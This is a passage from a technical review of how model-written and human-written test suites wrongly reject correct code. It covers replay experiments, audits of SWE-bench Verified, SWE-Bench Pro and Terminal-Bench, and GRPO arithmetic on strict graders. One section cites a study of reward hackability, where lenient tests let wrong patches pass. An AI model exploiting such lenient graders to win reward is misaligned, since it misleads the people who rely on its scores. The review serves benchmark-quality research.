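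The rates also describe hard tasks, because the selection removed those where agents easily wrote a working test. They would need adjustment before being applied to a typical training set.

### Adding correct solutions while the tests stay fixed

In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment that separates broken tests from over-strict ones more cleanly. It used 300 tasks from 17 existing benchmarks, covering repairs to real projects, olympiad programming and numerical optimisation. Each task comes with a reference solution, four valid alternatives and five invalid solutions. The four alternatives had to differ in program structure as well as wording. Two experts checked the original tests for gaps and for dependence on one implementation, and excluded any task they still had doubts about. The agents wrote their tests from the requirement alone and saw none of the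 ten solutions.

Li and colleagues report the best configuration from each of six model families. The test suites accepted between 50.33% (GLM 5.3) and 77.00% (Qwen3.8 Max) of valid alternatives, with GPT-5.6-sol at 61.33%. Five of the six were again better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The exception was Qwen, which rejected only 66.00% of invalid solutions. These acceptance rates still include suites that reject every solution.

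The more useful result comes from 50 of the tasks, for which Li and colleagues gathered seven valid alternatives instead of four. They kept each suite fixed and added the alternatives one at a time. A suite initially counted as successful if it failed on the initial code and passed on the reference solution, and it stopped counting once it rejected an added alternative. Averaged over the six configurations, the share of successful suites fell from 49.33% to 38.10% after five alternatives and to 37.33% after all seven.

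About a quarter of the suites that handled the reference solution correctly rejected at least one of seven other correct solutions. The calculation excludes suites that reject the reference, so broken suites can't inflate the figure much, but crashes and timeouts on the added solutions still can. The last two alternatives removed less than a percentage point, either because the remaining suites were tolerant or because the later solutions resembled the earlier ones.

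The figures of a quarter here and more than half in SWEPATCHTEST are compatible, because each SWEPATCHTEST suite is run against about 45 correct patches instead of seven and so has many more chances to reject one.

Li and colleagues also had two experts classify 286 failures. Half were faulty checks, 34.6% were gaps in what the tests covered, and 15.4% were errors in the tests' own execution. These categories don't separate strict tests from lenient ones. One faulty check, for a program that parses brackets, tested only the number of groups returned, so it accepted a program that threw valid groups away. One execution error came from a broken test that passed an extra argument to a function and failed even on the reference solution.

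### Tests written with the reference patch in view

In many training pipelines, the model that writes the tests can see the reference solution. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated tests written this way. Its system, SessionFarmer, turns records of developers working with coding agents into self-contained tasks. GPT-5.6-sol wrote the tests with access to the code before and after the original change.

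One experiment took the first test suite the model submitted for each of 30 tasks, before a refinement loop revised it, and replayed patches from two other models against it, with three attempts per model on each task. GPT-6-astra judged which patches were correct, and three uncertain patches per model were excluded. The first suites rejected 34 of the 50 correct patches by GPT-5.6-terra (68.0%) and 38 of the 47 by GPT-5.5 (80.9%).

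Lu, Zeng and colleagues attribute these numbers to tests that required implementation details of the reference patch. But the 30 tasks were ones whose tests the refinement loop later changed, so they aren't a random sample of the benchmark's 242, and every one of these suites had some known fault. The fault wasn't always strictness. Only 10 of the 30 suites caught every deliberately broken version of the reference patch, so many of them needed changes because they accepted incorrect patches.

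Some of the suites may also have been broken. Only 21 of the 30 passed the basic checks, which required passing the reference patch, failing the starting code and giving the same result each time. The other nine graded at most 27 patches from each model. In the worst case, all 27 were correct but rejected. That would leave 7 rejections among 23 correct patches (30%) for GPT-5.6-terra and 11 among 20 (55%) for GPT-5.5. Broken suites therefore can't explain all of the rejections, but they could explain a large part, and the remaining counts are small.

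GPT-6-astra, rather than a person, labelled these patches. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions with their requirements and found that the models often called correct code wrong. Asking for an explanation and a fix made this worse. Those models were older or smaller, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-6-astra may do much better. If it also called correct patches wrong, those patches were left out of the calculation, and the tests that failed them were counted as right. If it instead called wrong patches correct too often, the published rates are too high.

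On 150 patches for 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the official tests failed 32.5% of the patches that the same judge considered correct. SessionFarmer's first suites failed about twice that share, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different and chosen in a different way. The 32.5% figure also matters for SWEPATCHTEST, which takes more than half of its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and uses the official test results as its labels. SWEPATCHTEST's screening removed over a third of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks for poor tests, so the remaining labels should be more accurate than that figure suggests.

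### Replaying one solution

The cheapest replay uses only the reference solution, so it can find broken tests but not over-strict ones.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that 61.9% of model-written repair tests fail the reference patch. Rajan was studying the opposite problem, tests that are too lenient. For tasks in SWE-bench Verified that accepted a wrong patch, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write an additional test to reject it. When Rajan tried to run 111 of these tests on the reference patches, 40 passed, 65 failed, and six crashed or never ran. The 61.9% figure excludes those six, so it is 65 of 105.

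On closer inspection, six failing tests from another run had ordinary bugs, including a wrong import path, a function call that repeated an argument, and an assertion that expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. Tests with such bugs would probably reject any correct patch, so the 61.9% measures broken tests, not over-strict ones. Some of the 40 tests that passed may be over-strict, but Rajan didn't run them on other correct patches.

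The percentage probably overstates the failure rate for a typical first attempt, too. Whenever a test failed the reference patch, the model tried again, so the tasks it failed most often contributed the most tests. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much less capable than the models that wrote tests for SWEPATCHTEST.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) reports a much better result from nearly the same procedure. In its pipeline for terminal tasks, one agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, and neither sees the other's work. To check the tests, its developers applied the test-writing stage to 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and ran the official solutions against the resulting tests. The official solution passed on 91% of the tasks they sampled.

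The pipeline has several advantages over Rajan's set-up. The agent reviews its tests against a rubric and revises them before anyone measures them, and it writes ordinary tests instead of trying to catch one particular bad patch. Terminal-Bench tasks also come with instructions that people have spent a lot of time tightening.

The 91% figure probably overstates how often the tests would accept varied correct solutions. Each task contributed only one solution, and Li and colleagues found that about a quarter of the suites that handled the reference solution correctly rejected one of seven alternatives. The figure also doesn't penalize leniency, since an empty test suite would score 100%. However, a model judge rated 88% of the synthesized tests as matching the official ones in meaning, which is some evidence that they weren't empty.

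### Programming contests

Contest problems avoid many of these difficulties. A program reads input and prints output in a format that the problem fully specifies, so a test has no reason to depend on a file path or a helper function. Contest websites also have their own judges, whose verdicts don't depend on model-written tests.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used those verdicts to evaluate HARDTESTS, a collection of tests. GPT-4o wrote some of the inputs directly and wrote programs to generate the rest. The expected outputs came from human solutions, and the researchers accepted them only when two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. They then had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, and got verdicts by submitting the programs to the contest site Codeforces or by running official tests from AtCoder, another contest site. They also used ten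 human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems.

They compared HARDTESTS with two older datasets. TACO uses inputs written by language models, while CodeContests makes new inputs by altering existing ones. These are the false-negative rates, worked out from the paper's figures for recall (the share of correct programs that pass):

| Who wrote the programs | HARDTESTS | CodeContests | TACO |
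|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.3% | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.7% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 11.0% | 24.6% |
| People | 7.0% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The lowest of these rates are far below any in the code-repair experiments. But each is an unweighted average over four difficulty levels, and the rates vary a lot between levels. For programs by the 7B model, HARDTESTS wrongly failed about 2% on each of the two easiest levels and 25% on the third.

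Harder tests can catch more incorrect programs without wrongly rejecting many more correct ones. With only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, the tests wrongly failed 2.3% of GPT-4o's correct programs, and 80.9% of the programs that passed were correct. With the full set of inputs, the tests wrongly failed 3.5% of the correct programs, and 93.2% of those that passed were correct. The added inputs are harder, such as very large ones that expose slow programs, but a correct, fast program can handle them however it is written.

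Contest problems do have one common source of over-strict grading, which is that many have several valid answers. Suppose a problem gives a number `n` and asks for any two positive integers that add up to it. For 10, the reference solution might print `1 9`, but `4 6` is just as good. A grader that compares text would reject it. The problem needs its own checker:

```python
def is_valid(n, output):
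    a, b = map(int, output.split())
    return a > 0 and b > 0 and a + b == n
```

In HARDTESTS, 25.4% of problems needed a custom function to compare answers, and GPT-4o wrote those functions too. Some only have to ignore the order of a list, while others have to check answers such as sequences of moves, where two valid answers may be completely different.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special checker, so it doesn't measure how often models get checkers wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) keeps such problems and has an agent write the checkers. For problems with one valid answer, the agent picks a ready-made checker. The paper reports that most of the agent's errors were on problems with several valid answers, and that these errors more often meant rejecting a correct answer than accepting a wrong one.

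Testing a checker helps only if the test cases are right. *AutoCode* (2025) has a model write 40 example outputs with the verdict each should receive, then write three checkers, and keeps the one that agrees best with those verdicts. This should catch plain coding mistakes, but if the model wrongly thinks the problem has only one valid answer, it may put the same mistake in the examples, and the strictest checker will score best. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) has a model review each checker and correct it where necessary. On 700 problems that needed a checker, this raised the pass rate by 27.5%, but the paper credits the change mainly with reducing false positives, so the result is weak evidence about correct answers that the original checkers rejected.

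## Audits of graders already in use

An audit starts from the grader instead of a pool of solutions. A person or a model reads the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, sometimes alongside failed attempts, and looks for tests that require something the instruction doesn't. This works even on tasks that no model has solved, where a replay would have no correct solutions to run. The result is usually the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of correct solutions rejected, and it depends on which tasks the auditors chose, since they often start with those that models fail.

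### Model-written tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, to catch wrong patches that pass the original tests. Because GPT-5 could see the reference patch, the pipeline includes two steps to keep the tests from requiring details specific to that patch. First, the model looks for tests that expect such details, such as one exact error message, and rewrites them to be more general. Second, it writes variants of the reference patch, and three models vote on whether each variant behaves the same as the original. If an equivalent variant fails a test, the model loosens that test.

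The researchers then inspected the results by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks still had tests that depended on the reference patch. They revised or removed the assertions responsible. Two automated clean-ups had already been applied, so GPT-5's first drafts were presumably worse. The count also includes only the cases that a reader noticed.

The corrected tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Yu and colleagues treat all the rejected patches as wrong. They examined 100 of them and attributed 82 to faulty logic or incomplete fixes, and they report no category for correct patches. But the 53 corrected tasks account for 501 of the rejections, or about nine per task, compared with fewer than four per task elsewhere. GPT-5 may have written more demanding tests for those 53 tasks, or some of the tests may still be too strict.

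It isn't always clear whether a test is over-strict or has caught a real error. The paper's opening example is a Django task about passing a database password through an environment variable. One of the new tests supplies a password that isn't a string and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it to one. Yu and colleagues count these rejections as correct, because environment variables have to be strings. A reviewer who assumed that passwords are always text might have counted the test as a 54th over-strict case.

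Audits of generated tasks can also leave out the grader. Lu, Zeng and colleagues, who built SessionFarmer, asked four engineers to review 28 tasks that the system had generated from the engineers' own work, with two engineers reviewing each task. The engineers accepted the written instructions in all 52 reviews that got as far as the instructions. The review didn't cover the unit tests, so the acceptance rate is not evidence that those tests graded solutions fairly.

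### SWE-bench Verified

The other large audits mainly cover human-written tests. They show what auditors can find and what they tend to miss, but their fault rates don't apply to model-written graders.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

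The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 kept failing them. A faulty test is one reason a capable model keeps failing. The audit found serious faults in 82 of these tasks. If none of the other 362 tasks had a serious fault, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, and 9.8% of tasks would have tests that enforce implementation details. For the whole benchmark to have a rate of 59.4%, another 215 of those 362 tasks would need serious faults, even though o3 solved them reliably.

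The true rate is probably somewhat above 16.4%. If a model solves a task every time, the grader isn't broken, but it may still be over-strict. All 64 attempts came from one model, which may make the same choices each time, and those choices may happen to match the reference patch. The model may also have memorized the patch in training, which OpenAI found to be common.

These tasks had already been screened. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with over-specific tests or vague descriptions, and the benchmark consists of the 500 they kept. The experts missed at least 82 faulty tasks. It is evidently hard to read a test and think of other ways to solve the task, even for people looking for this problem.

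### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February. By July it had audited that benchmark too, and it withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and the filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two more detailed reviews of those 286 followed. In one, agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

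OpenAI's 30% figure for "broken" tasks covers any serious fault, including tests that are too lenient, not just over-strict graders. The engineers gave low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Roughly a quarter of the benchmark had some other main fault, and most of those faults can make correct work fail. The other 445 tasks didn't get the deeper review, so the totals leave out any faults the filter missed.

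An independent auditor reviewed 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common problem with the graders. One task, for example, was to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. The audit also found a task whose tests require a bug that the developers later fixed, so every correct solution fails.

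The way each audit chose its tasks could explain much of this difference. OpenAI's filter drew partly on failed attempts, which reveal a strict test when the rejected solution looks correct. This method tends to miss lenient tests, because they let wrong solutions pass. A random sample doesn't have this bias. The auditors may also have set different thresholds for calling a test suite faulty, since nearly every suite leaves something unchecked.

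A third audit produced a much higher headline figure. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so they changed or removed 66% of the benchmark. Several of them work at Scale AI, which maintains it. They count each task once, under the fault that its main edit addressed:

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
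| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

More than half of the repairs concern the grading setup. Many of these only changed a script to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Running the whole project's tests can fail a correct patch, for example when an unrelated test times out, but that failure has little to do with how the patch solves the problem.

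The first two rows are closest to over-strictness and total 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. That is close to the rough quarter in OpenAI's audit, even though the 66% and 30% figures look irreconcilable. Even 21% may be too high, because only 25 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements came from problems that engineers had individually confirmed. The other 94 came from a final pass over the whole benchmark, which mostly added short statements of values, names or orderings that the tests already enforced. These additions are sensible, but they don't show that any correct solution had failed without them.

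Dan and colleagues also tested whether reading a task is enough to find its faults. First, an agent compared each task's instruction, tests and reference patch without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed its reports. This flagged 161 tasks. Then four combinations of model and agent program attempted every task, and a language model examined the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed. One had a mismatch that is easy to miss when reading the task but obvious once a reasonable solution fails. The agent had to report the name of a Mac application, and following the instruction gave `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removes the ending.

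Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking all 200 flagged tasks and rejected the complaint in 45 cases. Most of the rejected complaints were about instructions that supposedly gave away the solution, not about strict tests.

Some evidence suggests that the confirmed diagnoses were right. Dan and colleagues followed 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which every agent had failed before the repair. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15. The tests hadn't changed, so the missing information had probably been the obstacle.

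### Two counts of the same wrongful rejections

When the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026, it published a comparison with SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reported that the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. By this measure, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time, and DeepSWE's did so 1.1% of the time.

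The replay by Lu, Zeng and colleagues was a similar check, with three attempts per task by GPT-5.6-terra. SWE-Bench Pro's official tests rejected 32.5% of correct patches, and the tests for 50 DeepSWE tasks rejected 27.8%. The two benchmarks are almost level in this replay, whereas DeepSWE, which is Datacurve's own benchmark, is about twenty times better in Datacurve's figures.

Much of the disagreement between the reported rates comes from their different denominators. Datacurve's "24% of the time" must mean that correct patches that were rejected made up 24% of all attempts, because the coverage also reports 8.5% for wrong patches that passed and a total of about 32% wrong verdicts. If 24% were a share of correct patches and 8.5% a share of incorrect ones, the total would be a weighted average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%. As shares of all attempts, they add up to 32.5%.

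Lu, Zeng and colleagues give both versions. The patch counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the lower bounds for Datacurve hold because wrong patches that passed can't also be correct.

| Benchmark and audit | Correct but rejected, as a share of all attempts | As a share of correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve | 24% | at least 26% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Lu, Zeng and colleagues | 17.3% (26 of 150) | 32.5% (26 of 80) |
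| DeepSWE, Datacurve | 1.1% | at least 1.1% |
| DeepSWE, Lu, Zeng and colleagues | 3.3% (5 of 150) | 27.8% (5 of 18) |

The audits roughly agree about SWE-Bench Pro when their rates use the same denominator. DeepSWE's 3.3% (five wrongly rejected patches out of 150) looks low mainly because its tasks are hard, and the judge considered only 18 of the patches correct. Five out of those 18 gives a false-negative rate of 27.8%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 50%.

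The different denominators explain only part of the gap between the audits. If a third of Datacurve's DeepSWE attempts were correct, 1.1% of all attempts would be only about 3% of the correct ones, still far below 27.8%. The audits also differ on leniency, which both measure as a share of all attempts. Datacurve found that DeepSWE's tests passed wrong patches in 0.3% of attempts, and Lu, Zeng and colleagues found 17.3%. In their sample the tests passed 39 patches, and GPT-6-astra labeled 26 of those wrong.

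Either DeepSWE's tests are much more lenient than Datacurve believes, or one of the judges is unreliable. The tasks and models also differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If GPT-6-astra was too harsh and all 39 passing patches were correct, the tests rejected 5 of 44 correct patches, or 11%. Human review of the disputed patches would settle this. Until then, DeepSWE's tests probably reject a smaller share of correct work than SWE-Bench Pro's, but the advantage is much less certain than 1.1% against 24% suggests. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the answer.

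The same problem arises wherever two rates come from different sets of patches. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, which compares 33 studies and audits, does not pool their rates.

### Terminal tasks

Command-line tasks are closer to the generated training tasks described earlier. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks that came from human contributors and were extensively reviewed before release. They repaired 28 of the tasks and released the revised benchmark as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

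Of the 28 tasks, 16 (57%, or 18% of the benchmark) had tests that didn't match the instruction. For example, the tests for a task about speeding up a database query also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction never mentioned. In 43% of the 28, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release, and in 29% the container had too little memory, time or disk space. Some tasks had more than one of these faults. Any of them can make a correct solution fail, but only the mismatches concern what the tests require.

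Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after repairs, mainly to the tests. Agents had often been solving these tasks already, but the old tests had rejected their solutions. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion that a test looks strict. The five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates across the 28, which shows that a few bad graders can cause most of the damage.

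The better agents gained the most. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, improved by over 7 percentage points more than the general trend, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and an agent that can't solve a task doesn't lose points when the grader rejects correct solutions to it. The order of the agents barely changed, so comparing only the rankings would have revealed little of the problem.

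The audit used agents to find faults and people to approve the repairs. The agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repaired tasks, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures probably overstate the agents' accuracy, because their reports helped to produce the list.

In a second, more independent trial, the agents examined 34 randomly selected tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Human reviewers checked all 34 and confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks that the agents had flagged. They also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. At least 35% of the sample therefore had some kind of fault, although the collection's developers had not yet finished checking it.

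*Veritas* ran the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and they failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. Another ten tasks gave no verdict. These results come from one team's computers, so they may reflect the setup more than the tests. This check doesn't detect over-strict graders, but a model training on that setup would still have received zeros for correct work.

### Models as auditors

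Reading every task by hand takes a lot of work, so several projects use a model for the first check. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single call and asks it to look for contradictions. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script looked for the drugs' ordinary names.

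Tu and colleagues also compared BenchGuard with human experts on 50 bioinformatics tasks. They split the experts' revisions to 17 of the tasks into 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly, for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. The most frequent problem, also familiar from code repair, was that the instructions left choices open but the graders accepted only the choices in the reference solution. All five models also detected an error that the experts had missed, in which one task's reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data.

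Such wide coverage produces a lot of noise. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including many duplicates. Tu and colleagues set aside the findings that matched the experts' revisions, sorted through the remaining 272, and found five tasks with strong signs of further faults. That took them under an hour, so the tool is still useful for deciding where to look, but a raw count of its findings shouldn't be used as a fault rate.

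*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to 168 benchmarks. Its auditor can run code and explore the container as well as read files. This should help it find faults that reading alone would miss, given what Dan and colleagues learned from running agents.

All of these methods depend on a model's or a person's opinion about what the instruction requires. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to replace part of that opinion with a proof. One agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Another agent translates the tests into Lean. The system then tries to prove that no program $f$ can satisfy both:

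$$\neg \exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f) \wedge \mathrm{Test}(f)$$

This statement describes a broken grader. For an over-strict grader it is false, because the reference solution satisfies both the specification and the tests. The trouble there is that some other program $g$ satisfies the specification and fails the tests:

$$\exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f) \wedge \mathrm{Test}(f) \quad \text{and} \quad \exists g.\ \mathrm{Spec}(g) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Test}(g)$$

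SpecGuard doesn't look for such a $g$. If the description doesn't specify whether a key should be called `skipped` or `skipped_oversized`, SpecGuard should return "inconclusive". But its specification is a runnable program that has to produce a definite output, so the specification may use one name, and SpecGuard may then "prove" a conflict with a test that expects the other. A valid proof shows only that the two translations conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 specifications from successful proofs by hand and considered 52 faithful to the task.

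Most of their evaluation used SWE-bench tests that they had altered to contradict the description. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict for 51.1% of these tasks and reported one for 6.0% of the unaltered tasks. When an altered test concerned behaviour that the description didn't specify, SpecGuard was inconclusive in 56.9% of runs but still certified a conflict in 32.0%. They also collected 22 real contradictions between tests and intended behaviour from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of these, eight with a proof, found no conflict in one, and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

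## Theory: what a rejected correct solution does to a training update

Replays and audits count a grader's wrong verdicts, but they don't show what training on those verdicts does to a model. Part of the answer follows from the arithmetic of the training method. Take the invented CSV task from earlier, with a grader that has only one fault. It opens the report at `/app/output/report.csv`, where the reference solution saves it, although the instruction allows any location under `/app`. Suppose the policy's rollouts divide like this:

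| Kind of solution | Share of rollouts | Fair grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's style: right report, saved at the reference solution's path | 0.1 | Pass | Pass |
| Alternative style: right report, saved somewhere else | 0.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong report | 0.4 | Fail | Fail |

The policy solves the task 60% of the time, but the strict grader passes only 10% of its rollouts, so the false-negative rate is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. That is high for an average over many graders but not for a single bad one.

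### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. If a rollout passes with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The strict grader passes 10% of rollouts and the fair grader passes 60%. In a group of eight, the chance that all rollouts get the same grade is $0.1^8 + 0.9^8$, or 43%, with the strict grader and $0.6^8 + 0.4^8$, or 1.7%, with the fair one. In nearly all of the strict grader's same-grade groups, every rollout is marked as failing, and in 99.8% of those at least one rollout had solved the task.

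The policy still has to generate all eight rollouts before anyone knows that the group is useless. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 49% to 58% of training-step time on its own workloads, and cites other measurements from about 70% to over 90%. An agent working in a container also spends time waiting for its commands to run.

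A training log full of zeros is weak evidence of strict graders, though, because uniform groups are common anyway. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a small model attempted 37,970 maths problems eight times each and was either always right or always wrong on 51.4% of them. Only around 20% of prompts gave any signal in the tool-calling runs from *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026).

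Uneven task difficulty explains many of the uniform groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If every task has a pass rate of 0.5, under 1% of groups of eight are uniform. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.1 and half 0.9, the average is the same, but 43% of groups are uniform. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average pass rate, variation between tasks can only raise the share of uniform groups. In one of the paper's runs, which used groups of four, 69% of the logged groups were uniform and 55% were all failures.

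Measuring the grader's share of the waste requires rechecking the rejected rollouts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a rule-based grader that compares final answers to maths problems. Early in training, with eight rollouts per problem, the grader found no correct rollout for 50% of problems. When two language models rechecked the answers, that figure fell to 35%. So on about three in ten of the apparently unsolved problems, the policy had found a correct answer but learned nothing from it. The problems were chosen to be hard, and the gap narrowed later in training.

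### A group with one pass

With the strict grader, 38% of groups contain exactly one pass. That is two-thirds of all the groups that produce an update. Consider one with a typical mix of solutions, and the advantages each grader would give it:

| Rollouts | Fair grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the author's style | +0.77 | +2.65 |
| 4 in the alternative style | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| 3 wrong | −1.29 | −0.38 |

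(Some implementations, including Koyluoglu's, use the sample standard deviation, which turns +2.65 and −0.38 into +2.47 and −0.35.)

The four correct alternatives get the same advantage as the three wrong reports because GRPO computes advantages from rewards alone. A missing folder therefore counts as much as a list of the wrong people.

The policy doesn't necessarily unlearn how to solve the task. Suppose all five correct rollouts filter people by age in the same way, and the wrong ones don't. That step gets +2.65 once and −0.38 four times, a total of about +1.13, so the update still makes it more likely. Only the four alternatives save the file somewhere else, so that step totals −1.51 and becomes less likely. The update therefore encourages what the alternatives share with the passing rollout and discourages what makes them different. If every rollout in a group fails, the shared steps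 get no credit either.

### Where repeated updates lead

The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a simple picture of many such updates. Let $p_i$ be the probability of solution type $i$ and $r_i$ its reward. Then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

A type grows if its reward is above the policy's current average and shrinks if it is below. With the strict grader the average is 0.1, so the starting rates are:

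- author's style: $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = +0.09$
- alternative style: $0.5 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.05$
- wrong: $0.4 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.04$

The true success rate, which is the combined probability of the two correct styles, rises at a rate of 0.04. With the fair grader it would rise at $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, six times as fast. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes updates larger when rewards vary less and narrows the gap to a factor of about 3.7.

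Following the equation forward shows what the policy turns into. The units of time are arbitrary.

| | Start | $t = 2.2$ | $t = 4.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's style | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Alternative style | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 22% | 4% |
| True success, strict grader | 60% | 78% | 96% |
| True success, fair grader | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| False-negative rate, strict grader | 83% | 36% | 6% |

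Training with the strict grader eventually produces a policy that solves the task, but only in the author's style. The alternative style and the wrong solutions shrink by the same percentage, so their ratio stays at 5 to 4 throughout. Under the fair grader, the author's style and the alternative would keep their original ratio of 1 to 5, and the alternative would grow to 83% of rollouts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that the proof counts whatever gets the reward as success. With an over-strict grader, success means matching the style of the grader's author.

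How much damage the grader does also depends on the policy. The same test would be almost harmless if the policy already used the author's style half the time and the alternative 10% of the time. Fewer than 1% of groups would then be uniform, and true success would rise at 0.20 instead of 0.24. This might be the case for a model trained on graders written by a closely related model, since the two would tend to make the same arbitrary choices.

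At the other extreme, a policy that never produces the author's style learns nothing from the task. Each growth rate is multiplied by $p_i$, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but small probabilities are nearly as bad. At 0.001, only about one group in 125 would contain a pass.

### When true success can fall

The replicator equation is a simplification of GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives it as the small-step limit of a method that penalizes each update for moving far from the current policy. Plain GRPO follows a different equation because training adjusts the scores that a language model converts into probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Solutions that the policy samples more often have their scores adjusted more often.

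Under their equation for plain GRPO, true success in the same example still rises with the strict grader, but the gap between the graders is much wider. Without the division by the standard deviation, true success initially rises at a rate of 0.003 with the strict grader and 0.099 with the fair one.

With a different starting mix, true success falls at first. Suppose the policy solves the task 90% of the time, using the author's style in 10% of rollouts and the alternative in 80%. The strict grader repeatedly lowers the score of the alternative, which accounts for most rollouts. This frees probability for everything else, so wrong reports also become more common at first. The author's style eventually takes over in this model and success recovers, but a real training run might stop before then.

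Plain GRPO narrows the range of solutions even under a fair grader. Rad and colleagues show that when several types of solution are correct, the one that starts out most common eventually crowds out the rest. In the original example, that would be the alternative style, but the strict grader changes which style becomes dominant. So a loss of variety during training isn't enough to show that a grader is over-strict.

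### Random errors and the index J

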